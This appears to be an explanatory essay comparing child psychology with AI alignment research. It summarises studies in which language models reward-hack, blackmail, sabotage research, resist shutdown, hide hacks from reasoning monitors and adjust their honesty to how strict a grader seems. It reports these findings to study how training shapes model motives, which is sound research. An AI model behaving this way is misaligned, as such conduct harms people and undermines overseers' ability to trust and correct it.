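The protection can also be less complete than standard tests suggest. Tan and colleagues found that some other instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could still trigger the general misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem in GPT-4.1 even with a harmless instruction. An inoculated model may therefore have learned when to misbehave, which researchers could miss if they test it only under ordinary conditions.

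### How far this resembles a child's inference

Inoculation resembles self-perception theory's account of the sticker chart, in which a child attributes sharing to the stickers rather than to a wish to share. With inoculation, the instruction accounts for the cheating, and training changes the model's general behavior less. Tan and colleagues write of "explaining away" the malice that a model seems to find in its training examples. Developers want this effect when a model is trained on cheating, although parents worry about it when they reward sharing.

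But if the surprise account is right, the effect comes from the size of the update and doesn't require any inference about motives. The children with the markers also lost interest they already had, while inoculation mainly limits what a model learns during training.

The likeness is weaker still for beliefs acquired in advance. A girl who already believes that grabbing is part of a game doesn't need a reminder at every turn to keep her from concluding that she is a grabber. Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief could protect a model in this way. Before giving any rewards, they trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents, such as magazine-style articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests.

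This worked by every measure of belief the researchers used. The model spoke well of hacking, defended it when challenged and judged its own hacks more favorably. The researchers then rewarded it for hacking, with no inoculation prompt. Its misconduct scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and even the best run was worse than any run without the documents.

In another version, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, this model did cite consequences more often when explaining its moral choices. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and villainy that a model presumably picks up from human writing. The model's stated belief was a poor predictor of how the rewards would change it. However, they tested only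 one model in one environment, with far less text than a large company might use, and the documents had already raised one measure of misconduct before the rewards began.

### Good examples with and without reasons

Parents also explain their rules, which seems to help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations help a model too. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of trials on average. They then fine-tuned copies of it on different examples. (A token is a word or part of one.)

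| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

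The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, since every one of those examples showed an AI declining an opportunity much like the ones in the test. To produce the examples with reasons, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and act openly, and removed it before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but it spent more effort on its ethical obligations in the set with reasons.

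The result from the advice dialogues is the most interesting, because the AI faces no temptation in them. In each dialogue, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the AI what to do. The result is a little like a child snatching less after explaining to a friend why snatching is wrong. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

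That figure also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Rewriting an answer can improve its judgment as well as its explanation, and the instruction that produced the ethical reasoning also encouraged deference to people and rules. The examples with reasons may therefore have worked partly because they were better in other ways too.

All the figures in the table come from fine-tuning on examples. They compare examples with more reasons to examples with fewer, so they can't show whether reasons work better than rewards. To test that, researchers would have to reward some copies of a model for good conduct in a set of dilemmas and teach other copies the reasons for that conduct in the same dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues say they have also used their dilemmas in reinforcement learning, with similar effects, but they give no figures for a comparison.

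They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't written to address blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

### Teaching the reasons first

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues trained models on documents that explained a set of intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of behavior. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes one experiment in which two copies of a model were fine-tuned on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and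 the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy later leaned toward pro-American policy positions, and the second preferred accessible art and fashion.

Li's team also tested models in scenarios where an AI learns that it faces shutdown. With the documents, misconduct fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Documents that explained the values behind the rules worked better than the rules alone. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes twisted them, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible act that a rule was meant to prevent. The researchers did not test whether the benefit would survive reinforcement learning.

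In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such effects are. Their experiment resembles the sticker chart problem because two motives lead to the same act. A model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who did one or the other, then fine-tuned all the copies on 8,192 assignments in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

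Although both copies had trained on identical examples, they behaved differently when the two choices differed. The copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 2% of the examples (164) with ones that favored the opposite motive, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

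In a version with Gemma 4, the researchers also replaced the examples with rewards. After fine-tuning on examples, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, reading about it raised charter-following by 8%, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew regardless of what they had read. This is one of the few direct comparisons between examples and rewards, and the rewards left less of the taught motive intact. The experiment used an invented shipping game, and the researchers ran most conditions only once.

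### Asking models about their motives

Researchers can also ask models directly about their motivation. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old when the study appeared. They gave high ratings to explaining code and low ones to counting to a billion, and their ratings changed little when the researchers asked again.

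The ratings were also somewhat related to behavior. When a model consistently chose one of two tasks, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. Ratings correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the work, as judged by another model. A promise of $1,000 raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose a task, but didn't reliably improve their work. The experiment didn't train the models or withdraw the offer to see whether their interest fell, so it didn't test overjustification.

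The ratings don't establish that the models have motives like ours. A model learns from human writing which tasks people find dull, and that writing can influence both its ratings and its choices. Some models' answers expressed keenness to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's estimates of how motivated a typical human would be.

Stated motives can also stay the same while conduct changes. The 2% of contrary examples turned the charter-following model toward profit, but it still knew the charter and said it preferred following rules. In the reinforcement learning version, a model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap between models' answers about their own beliefs and their answers about Claude's.

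Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### The four tests on models

For a model, the hard version of the persistence test is further training. Kutasov and colleagues gave several copies of a smaller Claude model a round of reinforcement learning, and the copies first trained on text about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. But this round rewarded harmless behavior, so it was not meant to undo what those copies had learned. Training on the 164 contrary examples was a harder test, and the charter-following model failed it.

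Researchers have most often tested models in new situations. Training on the advice dialogues carried over well to dilemmas in which the AI had to act for itself, while training on the dilemmas themselves carried over less well to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

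Baines and colleagues tested models on rules, rather than scenarios, that the training examples left out. The examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. Training on text about all seven raised compliance with the two omitted rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

A model's good conduct can also depend on the name it is given. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. An adult who tells a child that she is generous hopes she will see herself that way in every situation, but some of the model's good behavior seems to have been tied to the character called Claude, and the model could be given a different character to play.

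Several of these experiments are temptation tests. The fictional dilemmas let the AI achieve its goal through blackmail or sabotage. Baines and colleagues also varied the size of the temptation by raising the price of the crew that the charter required. After training on consistent examples, the model followed the charter at about the same rate whatever the price, but after the 2% of contrary examples, it gave up the charter more readily as the price rose. The model had come to treat the norm as one cost among others, much as the argument about prices predicts, although a few examples caused the change here, not a penalty.

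It is harder to test whether a model behaves well when it thinks nobody is watching. The blackmail scenarios can't have been in Sonnet 4's original training data, because Anthropic published them later, but the model could still have recognized such a contrived story as a test.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, came closest to varying the audience. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for judging users' answers to simple sums, but also gave it points for agreeing with wrong ones. Each training prompt described how easily the grader could be swayed. In the final test, the researchers described a grader who couldn't be swayed at all, which the model had never encountered in training. It accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Results varied greatly between training runs, and three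 of the nine showed little improvement. In the successful runs, the model accepted more wrong answers when the researchers described a more lenient grader. It had learned to adjust its honesty to the grader described. This is useful to a developer who can always describe a strict grader, but a test of unsupervised conduct is meant to detect such adjustment.
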